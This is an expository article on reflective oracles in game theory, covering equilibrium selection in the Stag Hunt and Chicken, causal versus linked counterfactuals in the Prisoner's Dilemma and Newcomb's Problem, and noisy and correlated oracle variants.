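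Making the stag worth far more than a hare doesn't rule out the worse equilibrium either. If a hare were worth 0.04 instead of 3, the consistent probabilities would be 0, 0.01 and 1. A reflective oracle could still have both hunters chase hares, and they would earn a hundredth of what they could by hunting the stag together.

The labels on the actions can matter more than the payoffs. Suppose that the search of Leike and colleagues tries low answers first and that the hunters' queries come first on its list. If stag is action 1, the search settles on 0 and the hunters chase hares. Swapping the labels so that hare is action 1 would still give 0, but the hunters would then catch the stag.

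### What sharing an oracle does

The hunters coordinate only because they use the same oracle. Suppose the first hunter has an oracle under which both programs hunt stag, and the second has one under which both hunt hare. The first then waits for a stag alone and earns 0, while the second earns 3. Both oracles are reflective, but each describes how the programs behave when everyone uses that oracle, and here the hunters use different ones. Wyeth and colleagues run into this problem with games in which the players have different sets of actions. They consider giving each player a separate oracle, but the separate oracles would have to answer queries about each other consistently, so Wyeth and colleagues use a single oracle that handles every type of action. In Matching Pennies, using different oracles would do no harm, because the game has only one equilibrium and every reflective oracle produces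 it.

Coordination through an oracle also depends on how the players' programs are written, because the oracle's answers are tied to particular programs. Adding an idle instruction to each hunter's comparison machine produces two new machines, and so two new queries. By the argument for the converse, a single reflective oracle can answer 1 to the original pair's queries and 0 to the new pair's. The first pair then hunts stag and the second hunts hare, although both pairs face the same payoffs and reason in the same way. The members of the first pair also can't infer from their success what to expect from a new partner, because a hunter's comparison machine contains the partner's code, so a new pairing means new machines and new queries.

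Two players that run literally the same program are a special case. They build the same machine and pose the same query, so they take each action with equal probability, although their separate calls may give different answers. They can therefore reach only symmetric equilibria. This costs them nothing in the Stag Hunt, where all three equilibria are symmetric, but it does in Chicken. In that game two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight:

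| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each driver wants to do the opposite of the other. In two of the equilibria, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In the third, both decide by tossing a fair coin, earn 2 on average, and crash a quarter of the time.

Suppose action 1 is going straight and the payoffs are divided by 4. If the other driver goes straight with probability q, E returns 1 with probability 5/8 − q/4, which is above 1/2 only when q is below 1/2. If both drivers run the same program, q is also the oracle's probability of answering 1 to their common query. The program then behaves like the liar machine, because the oracle must answer 0 if q is above 1/2 and 1 if q is below 1/2, so only q = 1/2 is consistent. Every reflective oracle therefore makes each driver toss a fair coin, and replacing the oracle wouldn't help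 them.

If one driver's code contains an extra instruction that does nothing, the two drivers' queries differ, and the two unequal equilibria become possible. The oracle may send the driver with the extra instruction straight ahead for a payoff of 4 and make the other swerve for 1, or it may do the reverse, and the game gives no reason to favor either driver.

### Oracles and rules for selecting equilibria

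In the comments on the 2014 post, a reader asked Fallenstein about unequal outcomes of this kind, and whether the oracle would also determine the outcome of bargaining problems such as the Ultimatum Game. In that game, a proposer offers part of a sum of money to a responder, who can accept or refuse, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. Fallenstein agreed that the oracle determines which equilibrium the players reach.

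How much the oracle determines depends on how the game is written. Suppose the sum is $10, divided in whole dollars, and the responder commits to a minimum before seeing the offer. Any split is then an equilibrium, since a proposer who expects a minimum of $7 does best to offer $7, and a responder who expects an offer of $7 gains nothing by asking for less. If the responder instead consults the oracle after seeing the offer, the range of possible splits is much narrower. In Wyeth and colleagues' construction for games with several moves, players best-respond in every situation, including those that never arise. Such a responder accepts any positive offer, because a dollar is better than nothing. The oracle affects only the response to an offer of zero, where the responder is indifferent. If the responder would refuse zero more than a tenth of the time, the proposer offers $1. If the responder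 would refuse it less often than that, the proposer offers nothing.

Fallenstein added that an oracle is not quite a method of selecting equilibria. Many oracles produce the same equilibrium in a given game but differ in their answers about unrelated programs. In the Stag Hunt, for example, a given pair hunts stag under a continuum of reflective oracles, because the answers about truth-tellers outside the game can vary. And if two methods of selection lead to the same equilibrium, the oracle's answers about that game don't show which method was used.

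One can still build an oracle that selects equilibria by a rule. One writes each finite game as a standard set of programs with the payoffs in a table, uses the rule to choose an equilibrium for each game, and sets the oracle's answers to the players' queries to match. The extension theorem supplies the remaining answers. A theory of equilibrium selection therefore specifies part of an oracle. The best-known such theory is the one John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published in 1988.

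Harsanyi and Selten use two criteria that disagree about the Stag Hunt. The first, payoff dominance, favours one equilibrium over another if every player earns more in it. It selects stag, because joint stag hunting pays 4 and the other two equilibria pay 3. The second, risk dominance, compares how much the players would lose by deviating alone. With two players, it selects the equilibrium where the product of their losses is larger. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, analyse the rescaled version of the game, with a safe payoff x and a risky payoff of 1 or 0. A player who deviates alone loses x at the hare equilibrium and 1 − x at the stag equilibrium. With x = 3/4, the products are 9/16 for hare and 1/16 for stag, so hare is risk-dominant, as it is whenever x is above 1/2. A hunter who thought the other equally likely to hunt stag or hare would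 also choose hare.

Harsanyi and Selten rank payoff dominance first, so their theory selects stag. Van Damme and Carlsson note that the two knew the justification for this ranking was questionable, and in 1995 Harsanyi abandoned it in favour of risk dominance. Van Damme and Carlsson also doubt payoff dominance. They describe a bet that wins $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and loses $90,000 if the stranger declines. The better equilibrium is for both players to accept, but Van Damme and Carlsson expect that many people would hesitate even after talking it over. In experiments, too, people often fail to reach the better equilibrium.

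A computer can apply the whole procedure, which filters the equilibria for efficiency, symmetry and risk dominance, then breaks any remaining ties. *General Social Agents* (2025) used a slightly modified version to obtain a single equilibrium for each of 1,487 games. Among the games with several symmetric equilibria, this version selected payoff-dominant ones in 328 and risk-dominant ones in 1,026. In Chicken, neither dominance criterion separates the two unequal equilibria, because each driver prefers a different one and the products of the losses are equal. A rule that must treat identical players identically can select only the equilibrium in which both drivers toss coins, which is also the only one that identical programs can play.

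The usual argument for hunting hare is risk dominance, which matters because players are uncertain about one another. This argument is much weaker when the hunters share an oracle, because an agent with the oracle knows its partner's probability of hunting stag. If someone chose the oracle for the hunters and were sure that both would use it, hunting stag would carry no risk. Hunting stag is risky again if the partner might not use the same oracle. If the partner uses it with probability m and otherwise hunts hare, a hunter whose oracle selects stag gets 4m on average, which is more than the 3 for hare only when m is above 3/4.

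Accurate prediction alone does not lead the hunters to the stag, though in other models partial observation does. *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (Kuhle 2026) studies hunters who must prepare before they act. Each receives a noisy signal of the other's preparations and can then revise its plan. As the signals become more precise and cheaper, and given small random errors in play, the probability that both hunt stag approaches one in every equilibrium, even when hare is risk-dominant. Hunters with an oracle have no such chance to revise their plans after observing each other. The oracle's answers already take account of every reaction to them, so one hunter cannot first show willingness to hunt stag and then have the other respond.

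### Does a shared oracle assume what it should explain?

John Nash argued for his equilibrium concept by asking what a rational prediction of play would be. According to van Damme's *Strategic equilibrium* (2002), Nash required the prediction to be unique and usable by the players, and required that no player who knew it would have a reason to deviate from it. Only an equilibrium can meet the last requirement. But many games have several equilibria, and van Damme points out that the argument then seems to need a theory that selects one of them.

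A shared reflective oracle provides such a prediction, but one can object that this assumes the coordination that a theory of equilibrium ought to explain. Two hunters who know that both will hunt stag have no coordination problem left. Wyeth and colleagues raise this problem with their own results, calling the assumption that all players use the same oracle critical but hard to justify.

Fallenstein and colleagues instead aimed to remove the special status that classical game theory gives to players. In the oracle framework, an agent needs no list of players and no theory of how rational opponents behave. It maximises expected utility in an environment that may contain other agents, and equilibrium play follows as a theorem. The Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford University, described the agents as reaching equilibria "by their own faculties (rather than by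 fiat or assumption)". The players also don't have to agree on an oracle, because the oracle is part of the physics of their world and everything in that world has access to the same one.

This answers the objection about why the agents play an equilibrium at all, but not why they play one equilibrium rather than another. If two hunters chase hares, the only explanation is that the oracle answers 0 about their machines, and it could have answered 1 just as correctly. The choice is part of the physics of the agents' world rather than something the agents decide, and there is no further reason for it in the framework.

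Wyeth and colleagues speculate that a common oracle might be a fair model in some settings. One is a single agent predicting its own future actions, since it would naturally use the same oracle for itself and its environment. Others are the parts of one mind and the members of a common culture. Culture is the closest match to the Stag Hunt. For example, everyone drives on the left in some countries and on the right in others. Each driver's choice is the best response to everyone else's, but since the payoffs are the same on either side, a driver has to learn the local custom to know which side to use.

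## Why these agents defect in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the players meet once and have no later rounds in which to reward or punish each other. Unlike in the Stag Hunt, where a different oracle can raise both hunters' payoffs from 3 to 4, the agents here defect under every reflective oracle because of how they compare their actions.

### The calculation

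Dividing the payoffs by 4 gives each player a utility of 3/4 for mutual cooperation and 1/4 for mutual defection. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 1, and the cooperator gets 0. Let action 1 be cooperating. As in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting pays 1 more than cooperating whatever the opponent's probability of cooperating. Divided by 4, that is a difference of 1/4, so the comparison machine E returns 1 with probability

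(−1/4 + 1)/2 = 3/8.

This is below 1/2, so a reflective oracle must answer 0, and the agent defects.

The result holds even if the opponent randomises. E runs the opponent's program once to evaluate cooperating and once to evaluate defecting, and the opponent may act differently in the two runs. If it cooperates only in the run that evaluates cooperating, E compares 3/4 with 1/4 and returns 1 with probability 3/4. If it cooperates only in the other run, E compares 0 with 1 and never returns 1. These two cases are equally likely, so E returns 1 with probability 3/8 on average, the same as when the runs agree.

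In the Stag Hunt, the probability that E returns 1 depends on the oracle, so several answers can be consistent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is 3/8 under any oracle, even an incorrect one. Each player's query therefore has a single correct answer, and by Theorem 4.1 mutual defection is the only equilibrium. There is a continuum of reflective oracles, whose answers can differ on truth-tellers and endless programs, but they all give the same answers in this game. The agent still defects if the labels are swapped so that action 1 is defecting, because E then returns 1 with probability 5/8 and the oracle must answer 1. More generally, no reflective oracle can make these agents take an action that is strictly worse than another whatever the rest of the world does.

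### What the counterfactual program holds fixed

If F is the program that takes both players' actions and returns the outcome, then the first player's counterfactual program is F(a, A₂), which still calls the second player's program, A₂, for the other move. The second player's probability of cooperating is therefore the same whether a is 0 or 1, which makes the first player a causal agent.

When both players run the same program, A, the actual world is F(A, A), which makes two separate calls to A. The counterfactual program F(a, A) replaces only one of those calls. The other still queries the oracle on (E, 1/2), gets the answer 0 and defects. To evaluate cooperating, E therefore simulates one copy cooperating while the other defects, for a utility of 0. To evaluate defecting, it simulates both copies defecting, for a utility of 1/4. With a reflective oracle, E never reaches the 3/4 that both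 copies would get by cooperating.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, object to this step. Two identical deterministic agents cannot act differently, so the causal calculation relies on a case that could never occur. They propose changing the output of the shared decision algorithm instead, so that all its instances change together.

One can make that change here without touching the oracle. Replace the counterfactual program F(a, A) with F(a, a), which sets both copies' actions to a. Cooperating now has utility 3/4 and defecting has 1/4, so E returns 1 with probability

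(3/4 − 1/4 + 1)/2 = 3/4.

The oracle must answer 1, so both copies cooperate and earn 3. Every reflective oracle gives this answer about the linked machine and answers 0 about the causal one. The linked machine doesn't run the opponent's program, because it needs only two entries from the payoff table. Two causal agents defect and two linked agents cooperate even when all four use the same oracle, so the defection comes from the decision rule that the programmer builds on top of it.

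The general condition that Fallenstein and colleagues place on counterfactual programs allows the linked version. It requires only that the program match the actual world when given the action the agent actually takes. Both versions meet this condition, since causal copies defect and F(0, A) then gives mutual defection, while linked copies cooperate and F(1, 1) gives mutual cooperation. The later definition for games with several players excludes linking because it replaces only one player's action.

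Linking also changes the other two games when copies play them:

| Game between copies | Average payoff to each, causal | Linked E returns 1 with probability | Payoff to each, linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 3/4 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 3 or 4, depending on the oracle | 5/8 | 4 |
| Chicken | 2 | 1/8 | 3 |

In the Stag Hunt, linked copies hunt stag under every reflective oracle, so they no longer need a favourable one. In Chicken, they both swerve. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because either driver could get a payoff of 4 by going straight while the other swerved.

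Linking can also do harm. Suppose each copy earns 1 if their actions differ and nothing if they match. Setting both actions to 0 or both to 1 earns nothing, so the linked machine reports a tie. The oracle may then answer 0 every time, and the copies earn nothing. Causal copies behave like the liar machine in this game, choosing each action with probability 1/2 and earning 1/2 on average. The linked comparison leaves out the possibility that two calls to the oracle give different answers. When the answers are random, F(a, a) also violates the condition that a counterfactual program must match the actual world.

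### The case for defecting

A reader of the 2014 post asked whether the framework leads to mutual defection in the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma. Fallenstein confirmed that it does, and added, "I'm not advocating this as a desirable feature." Many philosophers would not consider this result a flaw.

Their best-known argument concerns Newcomb's Problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000, and nothing otherwise. Agents who leave the $1,000 usually find the million. But the contents of the opaque box are already fixed when the agent chooses, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more.

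*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) argues that the two puzzles are the same. In its version of the dilemma, each prisoner can take $1,000, and each gets a million if and only if the other leaves their $1,000. In Newcomb's Problem, the million depends instead on a prediction of whether the agent will take the $1,000. One way to make such a prediction is to put a replica of the agent in the same situation and see what it does. The replica needn't be perfect, and the prediction needn't come before the agent's choice, as long as that choice doesn't affect it. A fellow prisoner who thinks in a similar way is such a replica, so each prisoner faces a Newcomb problem in which the other's choice serves as the prediction.

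The payoffs here have the same form as Lewis's. A defector takes 1, and a cooperator gives the other player 3. Lewis calculates how reliable the replica must be before declining the smaller prize has the higher expected value conditional on the choice. If r is the smaller prize divided by the larger, the reliability must exceed (1 + r)/2. This threshold is 0.5005 for prizes of a thousand and a million. For prizes of 1 and 3 it is 2/3, so an evidential agent cooperates with an imperfect copy if the copy's reliability is above 2/3.

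Lewis would take the $1,000 even if the prisoners were certain to choose alike. A prisoner's choice has no effect on the partner's, so whatever the partner does, taking the money leaves the prisoner $1,000 richer than leaving it would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes between auspicious and efficacious acts. Cooperating with a psychological twin is auspicious, since it is good evidence that the twin cooperates, but it is not efficacious, because it does not cause the twin to cooperate.

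An oracle agent follows Lewis's reasoning exactly. Let action 1 be leaving the $1,000, and let the predictor be a program that fills the opaque box if O(A, 1/2) returns 1. The counterfactual program changes what the agent does with the boxes, but the predictor still queries the oracle about the original program A. Leaving the $1,000 therefore yields $1,000 less than taking it. With utilities scaled so that $1,001,000 is worth 1, E returns 1 with probability about 0.4995. This is below 1/2, so the oracle must answer 0 with certainty, however narrow the margin. The predictor also gets the answer 0 and leaves the box empty, so the agent receives only $1,000.

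Ratifiability can be used to test whether the agent defects only because it ignores what its choice reveals about its twin. According to Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, Richard Jeffrey introduced it as an equilibrium concept for individual decisions, in a theory he had designed to avoid causal notions. Joyce and Gibbard's causal version is the self-ratification test that both stag and hare pass in the Stag Hunt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only defection passes.

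Suppose the agent settles on cooperating. It infers that its twin will cooperate too, and against a cooperating twin it would get 4 by defecting instead of 3, so cooperating is not ratifiable. If it settles on defecting, it infers that the twin will defect, and switching to cooperation would lower its payoff from 1 to 0, so defecting is ratifiable. No randomised choice is ratifiable, because defecting yields 1 more than cooperating whatever the twin's probability of cooperating. The agent uses its similarity to the twin to predict the twin's move, but holds that prediction fixed when comparing its own options, so learning from its choice doesn't lead it to cooperate.

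Another argument concludes that the agents' similarity should be irrelevant to their decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes it to Ellery Eells, who argued that agents who know the common cause of their choice and the prediction learn nothing more about the prediction from the choice itself. For two copies that share an oracle, the common cause is the oracle's probability of answering 1 to their query. Once that probability is known, one copy's move gives no further information about the other's, because separate oracle calls are independent. The argument applies only to an agent that knows this probability while it is still deciding, and critics of Eells doubt that agents always know themselves so well.

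### The case against defecting

Copies who reason causally get 1 each, while copies who cooperate get 3 each. Soares and Fallenstein take this as evidence that causal decision theory misidentifies the best action. A causal theorist can reply that some unusual situations reward irrationality, a response the Stanford Encyclopedia reports for Newcomb's Problem. On this view, the cooperators do well because each faces a cooperating copy, and each would have done even better by defecting against it.

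The reply is harder to defend when the agent can choose its own program. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a causal agent that can rewrite itself before someone copies it and has the two copies play each other. Let action 1 be installing a program that always cooperates. The world program copies the agent that results from this choice, so replacing this one action changes both copies. Installing the program has utility 3/4, and keeping the old one has utility 1/4. E returns 1 with probability 3/4, just as with linked actions, and the causal agent gives up causal decision theory.

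If the chance to rewrite comes after the copying, the agent refuses it. Each copy treats the other's decision as a separate call, so installing the cooperative program lowers its payoff by 1/4, and E returns 1 with probability 3/8. The payoffs, the oracle and the agent's goals are the same whether the choice comes before or after the copying, but the timing changes how many later actions the choice causes.

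Causal theorists can accept much of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a compromise on Newcomb's Problem, according to which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to leave the $1,000, though irrational to leave it when the time comes. Similarly, both sides agree that a designer who writes an agent before it is copied will get better results against a copy with a cooperative program. They still disagree about whether to call the resulting cooperation rational. But even Soares and Fallenstein say that someone who could reprogram just one of the two copies, after the copying, should make it defect.

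Other philosophers have tried to justify the act as well as the disposition. A later theory, *functional decision theory*, treats an agent as one instance of a decision algorithm. *Cheating Death in Damascus* explains that the theory evaluates each possible output by what would happen if the algorithm gave that output everywhere it runs, and so recommends cooperating with a twin. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls that recommendation "insane". In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn uses a different notion of equilibrium to argue that mutual cooperation can be fully rational even in a single game.

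### Which calls count as the same decision

Linked substitution, unlike causal substitution, requires the programmer to decide which parts of the world change along with the agent's action. The choice seems obvious for two calls to the same program, but less so if one copy's code contains an extra instruction that does nothing. If the counterfactual program links only exact copies, each player regards the other's move as fixed, E returns 1 with probability 3/8, and both defect. A programmer who considers the extra instruction irrelevant can link the two calls by hand and restore cooperation. The oracle can't settle which linking is right, because it only answers questions about the counterfactual program that the programmer supplies.

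In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) describe a serious obstacle to their own approach: a theory may struggle to recognise the agent's algorithm in an opponent's code if the opponent uses another programming language or disguises the code. They also consider an opponent who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. In that case, a counterfactual program should link the two actions only partly, and such partial links are harder to find than exact copies.

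The effect of a partial link is easy to calculate once the link is specified. If the counterfactual program makes the opponent's action match a with probability m, cooperating has utility 3m/4 and defecting has utility (4 − 3m)/4. E then returns 1 with probability 3m/4.

| Probability m that the opponent's action matches | E returns 1 with probability | Agent's action |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3/8 | Defects |
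| 2/3 | 1/2 | Either |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | Cooperates |
| 1 | 3/4 | Cooperates |

When m is 1/2, the opponent's action doesn't depend on a, and E returns to its causal value of 3/8. Whoever writes the counterfactual program effectively chooses m, and therefore whether the agent cooperates.

One of the paper's two attempts to avoid this choice uses a proof search. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a proof that one of its actions would lead to each. Against an exact copy, it finds no proof that either action would let it exploit the other player. It then tries the next-best outcome, finds a proof that cooperating leads to mutual cooperation, and cooperates. The agent doesn't need to be told that it faces a copy, because any proof about the outcome already takes the copy's behaviour into account.

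The method needs a halting oracle to determine which proofs exist, and it has trouble with worlds that involve chance, where it may be impossible to prove that any particular outcome will follow. It can also go wrong when it analyses other programs. If a program provably never takes some action, then "if it takes this action, the best outcome follows" is trivially true because its first half is false, and the search may therefore recommend the action. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that they know of no satisfactory formal method for reasoning about what would follow if an algorithm gave an output it does not actually give.

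### Two separate questions

Causal agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma have only one fixed point, mutual defection, so no rule for selecting among fixed points can make them cooperate. Cooperation would require changing the agents' programs or what they can ask the oracle. In the Stag Hunt, by contrast, the hunters' programs allow a good fixed point, and the difficulty is getting an oracle that selects it.

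Changing the programs can bring the selection problem back. A forum post, *reflective oracles and superationality*, keeps the ordinary reflective oracle but changes the rule the players follow, so that they reach approximately Pareto-efficient outcomes in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the simplest version of that rule, two copies of a player may reach any such outcome, including ones that heavily favour one copy, and which one they reach depends on the oracle.

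## Adding noise or shared randomness to the oracle

Two changes to the oracle leave the agents' causal reasoning unchanged. The first adds small random errors to the oracle's answers, and the second lets its random answers to different players depend on each other. Jessica Taylor and five others explored both at a workshop at Stanford in May 2015, where they tried to find reflective-oracle counterparts of equilibrium concepts other than Nash equilibrium.

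### Oracle calls that sometimes go wrong

In 1975 Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter version of Nash equilibrium that accounts for mistakes. Each player has a small chance of taking an unintended action, and each strategy must still be a best response to opponents who make such mistakes. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of these games as the chance of a mistake shrinks to zero.

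The workshop applied this idea to oracle calls. Suppose a program that calls the oracle has probability ε of getting the result of a fair coin toss instead of the real answer. The noisy programs are still probabilistic oracle machines, so for each rational ε, some oracle answers correctly about them. If these oracles' answers converge as ε goes to zero, their limit is a trembling-hand reflective oracle.

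At least one such limit exists, because every sequence of oracles has a subsequence whose answers converge. The limit is reflective for the original programs. If a program returns 1 with probability above p under the limit oracle, its noisy version does the same under every oracle far enough along the subsequence. Those oracles must answer 1, so the limit does too.

Noise matters when an equilibrium depends on a tie, as in this game:

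| | Grab | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Grab | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Wait | 0, 2 | 2, 2 |

Grabbing is better than waiting if the other player grabs, and just as good if the other player waits, so waiting is weakly dominated. The game has two Nash equilibria, one in which both players grab and one in which both wait.

Let action 1 be waiting, divide the payoffs by 2, and let q be the probability that the other player waits. The comparison machine E then returns 1 with probability (1 + q)/4. If the other player always waits, this is exactly 1/2, so the oracle may answer 1 and both players may wait. With an error rate of 1%, the other player grabs with probability at least 1/200. E then returns 1 with probability at most 0.49875, so the oracle must answer 0, and both players grab except when they err. The same happens at every positive error rate, so mutual grabbing is the only equilibrium that remains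 as the error rate goes to zero. It gives each player a payoff of 1, compared with 2 in the equilibrium that noise removes.

Noise also narrows the possible outcomes of the Ultimatum Game when the responder commits to a minimum before seeing the offer. Without noise, any split of the $10 can be an equilibrium. With noise, the proposer sometimes offers between $1 and $6 by mistake, and a responder with a minimum of $7 rejects these offers and gets nothing. A minimum of $1 avoids this loss, so the proposer ends up offering $1 or nothing, just as when the responder decides after seeing the offer.

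Both pure equilibria of the Stag Hunt remain, because neither depends on a tie. If the oracle answers stag for both players, each hunts stag with probability 1 − ε/2, which is above the 3/4 threshold for any error rate ε below 1/2. If it answers hare for both, each hunts stag with probability ε/2, which is always too low to make stag worthwhile. The mixed equilibrium also remains, since the oracle can adjust its odds slightly to keep the overall probability of hunting stag at 3/4.

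There is still a continuum of reflective oracles when noise is added. A truth-teller that receives a coin toss instead of the oracle's answer 1% of the time still has three consistent answers, 0, 1/2 and 1, so the counting argument still works.

### One draw for every player

An ordinary reflective oracle answers each call independently, so it gives players no shared randomness. Two drivers in Chicken can each go straight half the time, but they can't also arrange for one to swerve exactly when the other goes straight. Players with a shared source of randomness can do this, and they may reach a correlated equilibrium. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) describes this concept, which Aumann introduced in 1974. In a correlated equilibrium, a random device draws a combination of actions, and each player sees only the action suggested to it. The players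 know the probability of each combination, and none can gain by departing from its suggestions while the others follow theirs.

Taylor later designed a kind of oracle that makes such suggestions. It starts with a probability distribution, D, over deterministic oracles, and a single draw from D fixes the answers to all the machines. There are finitely many machines, and all of them provably halt. Each machine outputs a query to find which of several options has the highest expected score. The query gives each option a score that depends on the drawn oracle's answers to the other machines.

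Write O(M) for the answer to machine M's query. D is a reflective oracle distribution if, for every machine M and every answer a that M has some chance of receiving,

a has the highest expected score among M's options, given that O(M) = a.

A tie for the highest score is enough. Because the expectation is conditional on the answer, a machine's answer also carries information about the answers other machines received.

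In Taylor's design, the draw fixes every answer in advance, but each player acts only on the answer to its own query, so Odd can't use the draw to learn Even's move in Matching Pennies.

The scores in M's query must not depend on O(M) itself. Otherwise the query could favour option 1 when the answer is 0 and option 0 when the answer is 1. An ordinary oracle handles such a query by answering at random, but that doesn't help here, because the scores are computed given the answer, and either answer is then wrong. The rule also means that a player cannot face an opponent that runs the same machine, because O(M) would then be the opponent's action too. The two programs must differ, if only by an instruction that does nothing.

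To show that a reflective distribution exists, Taylor considers distributions in which different machines' answers are independent, so learning that O(M) = a gives no information about the other answers. The condition then requires only that every answer with positive probability be a best option against the other machines' answers, as in a Nash equilibrium. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that such a distribution exists.

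Reflective oracle distributions form a convex set, unlike ordinary reflective oracles. If D₀ and D₁ are both reflective, then flipping a biased coin to decide which of them supplies the oracle gives another reflective distribution.

- If only one of the two distributions ever gives this answer, the draw must have come from that distribution, where a is a best option.
- If both can give it, each option's expected score is a weighted average of its conditional expected scores under D₀ and D₁. Option a has the highest score under both, so it also has the highest average.

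Two programs that copy each other have only three consistent behaviours under an ordinary oracle. With a shared draw, they can both return 1 with probability 0.7 and both return 0 otherwise. When one program receives the answer 1, its partner does too, so returning 1 copies the partner correctly.

### From reflective distributions to correlated equilibria

To model a game, let each player be a machine whose options are its actions. The score of an action is the payoff it would bring if the other players followed their own answers. Reflectivity then requires each answer to be the player's best action, given what the answer reveals about the others. Aumann writes this condition as a set of inequalities. With two players, let p(j, k) be the probability that the first receives j and the second receives k, and let h(j, k) be the first player's payoff from those actions. For every suggestion j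 and every alternative i,

Σₖ [h(j, k) − h(i, k)] p(j, k) ≥ 0.

The second player has matching inequalities. Dividing the left side by the total probability of suggestion j gives the average loss from playing i instead of j. The reflective distributions for the players' machines are therefore exactly the game's correlated equilibria.

The players still reason causally, because each score replaces only the player's own action and leaves the others' answers unchanged. Fallenstein and colleagues described their original reflection principle as similar to self-ratification. In Taylor's version the two conditions are the same, because the agent learns from the answer it receives before comparing its actions.

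Aumann argues that Nash equilibrium makes sense if each player knows which strategies the others are using, an assumption he considers restrictive. He assumes instead that the players start with the same probabilities for everything, including one another's actions. If it is also common knowledge that each player maximises expected utility given its information, their actions form a correlated equilibrium. No player needs to randomise, because the probabilities describe the other players' uncertainty about that player's definite choice. In Taylor's framework, D supplies the common probabilities, so the players must share D instead of an oracle. The framework doesn't explain how they came to share it.

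### Chicken with a shared draw

Aumann's version of Chicken has different payoffs from the earlier one:

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 2/3. Swerving has an expected payoff of 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 14/3, and going straight has the same expected payoff, 7 × 2/3 = 14/3.

Suppose the draw gives equal probability to the three outcomes without a crash. A driver who receives "straight" knows that the other will swerve, so going straight gives 7 and swerving would give 6. A driver who receives "swerve" knows that the other is equally likely to go straight or swerve, so swerving gives 4 on average and going straight would give 3.5. Both drivers therefore do best by following their answers, and each gets 5 on average. No lottery over the three Nash equilibria gives both drivers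 this much.

The average payoff rises further if both drivers swerve at the same time more often. Let w be the probability of each unequal outcome, so both drivers swerve with probability 1 − 2w and earn 6 − 3w on average. A driver who receives "swerve" would gain 1 by going straight if the other swerves and lose 2 if the other goes straight. Following the answer is therefore best only if 2w is at least 1 − 2w, so w must be at least 1/4. At w = 1/4 each driver earns 5.25 on average, the highest payoff in any symmetric correlated equilibrium.

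| Arrangement | Both swerve | One swerves | Crash | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed Nash equilibrium | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 14/3, about 4.67 |
| Equal weight on three outcomes | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 5 |
| Best symmetric correlated equilibrium | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 5.25 |

The workshop's first attempt at shared randomness also used a distribution over deterministic oracles, but did not condition on the answer. Each answer only had to be a best option against the other players' overall distribution of actions. The group called the result a joint Nash equilibrium, which accounts for correlation among a player's opponents but ignores correlation between the player and those opponents.

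In Chicken, this rule accepts an arrangement that makes the drivers crash a third of the time. Suppose both swerve with probability 2/3 and both go straight otherwise. Each driver swerves as often as in the mixed Nash equilibrium, so both actions appear equally good, and this is a joint Nash equilibrium. But a driver who receives "straight" can infer that the other driver did too, and would get 2 instead of 0 by swerving.

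The same rule rejects a fair coin toss that decides which driver goes straight while the other swerves. Following the toss is best for both drivers, because each result is a Nash equilibrium. Without conditioning on the toss, however, each driver faces an opponent who swerves half the time. Against that opponent, swerving has an expected payoff of 4 and going straight has 3.5, so the rule does not allow "straight" as an answer. The rule accepts each of the two pure equilibria but not their average, so joint Nash equilibria don't form a convex set.

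### What convexity makes possible

Gradual changes to a game, like gradual changes to a program, can force an ordinary oracle to jump from one answer to another. Suppose two players each earn 1 if their actions match, and action 1 carries a bonus t, which may be negative. Both play 0 when t is below −1, and both play 1 when t is above 1. Between these values, both matching outcomes are equilibria, and an ordinary oracle has to jump somewhere. With a shared random draw, the probability that both play 1 can be (1 + t)/2, which rises steadily from 0 to 1 as t goes from −1 to 1.

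Taylor proved a general version of this result. If the queries depend continuously on parameters, such as the game's payoffs or the players' policies, then the map from parameters to sets of reflective distributions is a Kakutani map, meaning that each set is non-empty and convex, and that limits of solutions solve the limiting problem. The existence and convexity proofs establish the first two properties. The third holds because, when a sequence of parameters and a matching sequence of reflective distributions both converge, any answer with positive probability in the limit also has positive probability in all sufficiently late distributions. The answer is therefore a best option in each of those distributions, and it remains one in the limit because "at least as good" comparisons are preserved there.

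A Kakutani map can still change suddenly. For example, an agent choosing between two prizes switches abruptly when the second becomes more valuable, although any mixture is acceptable when they are equally valuable. Kakutani's theorem requires the properties of such a map, which the sets of ordinary reflective oracles lack. Taylor hoped that players could use a Kakutani map to reason about how their own policies affect the equilibrium they reach.

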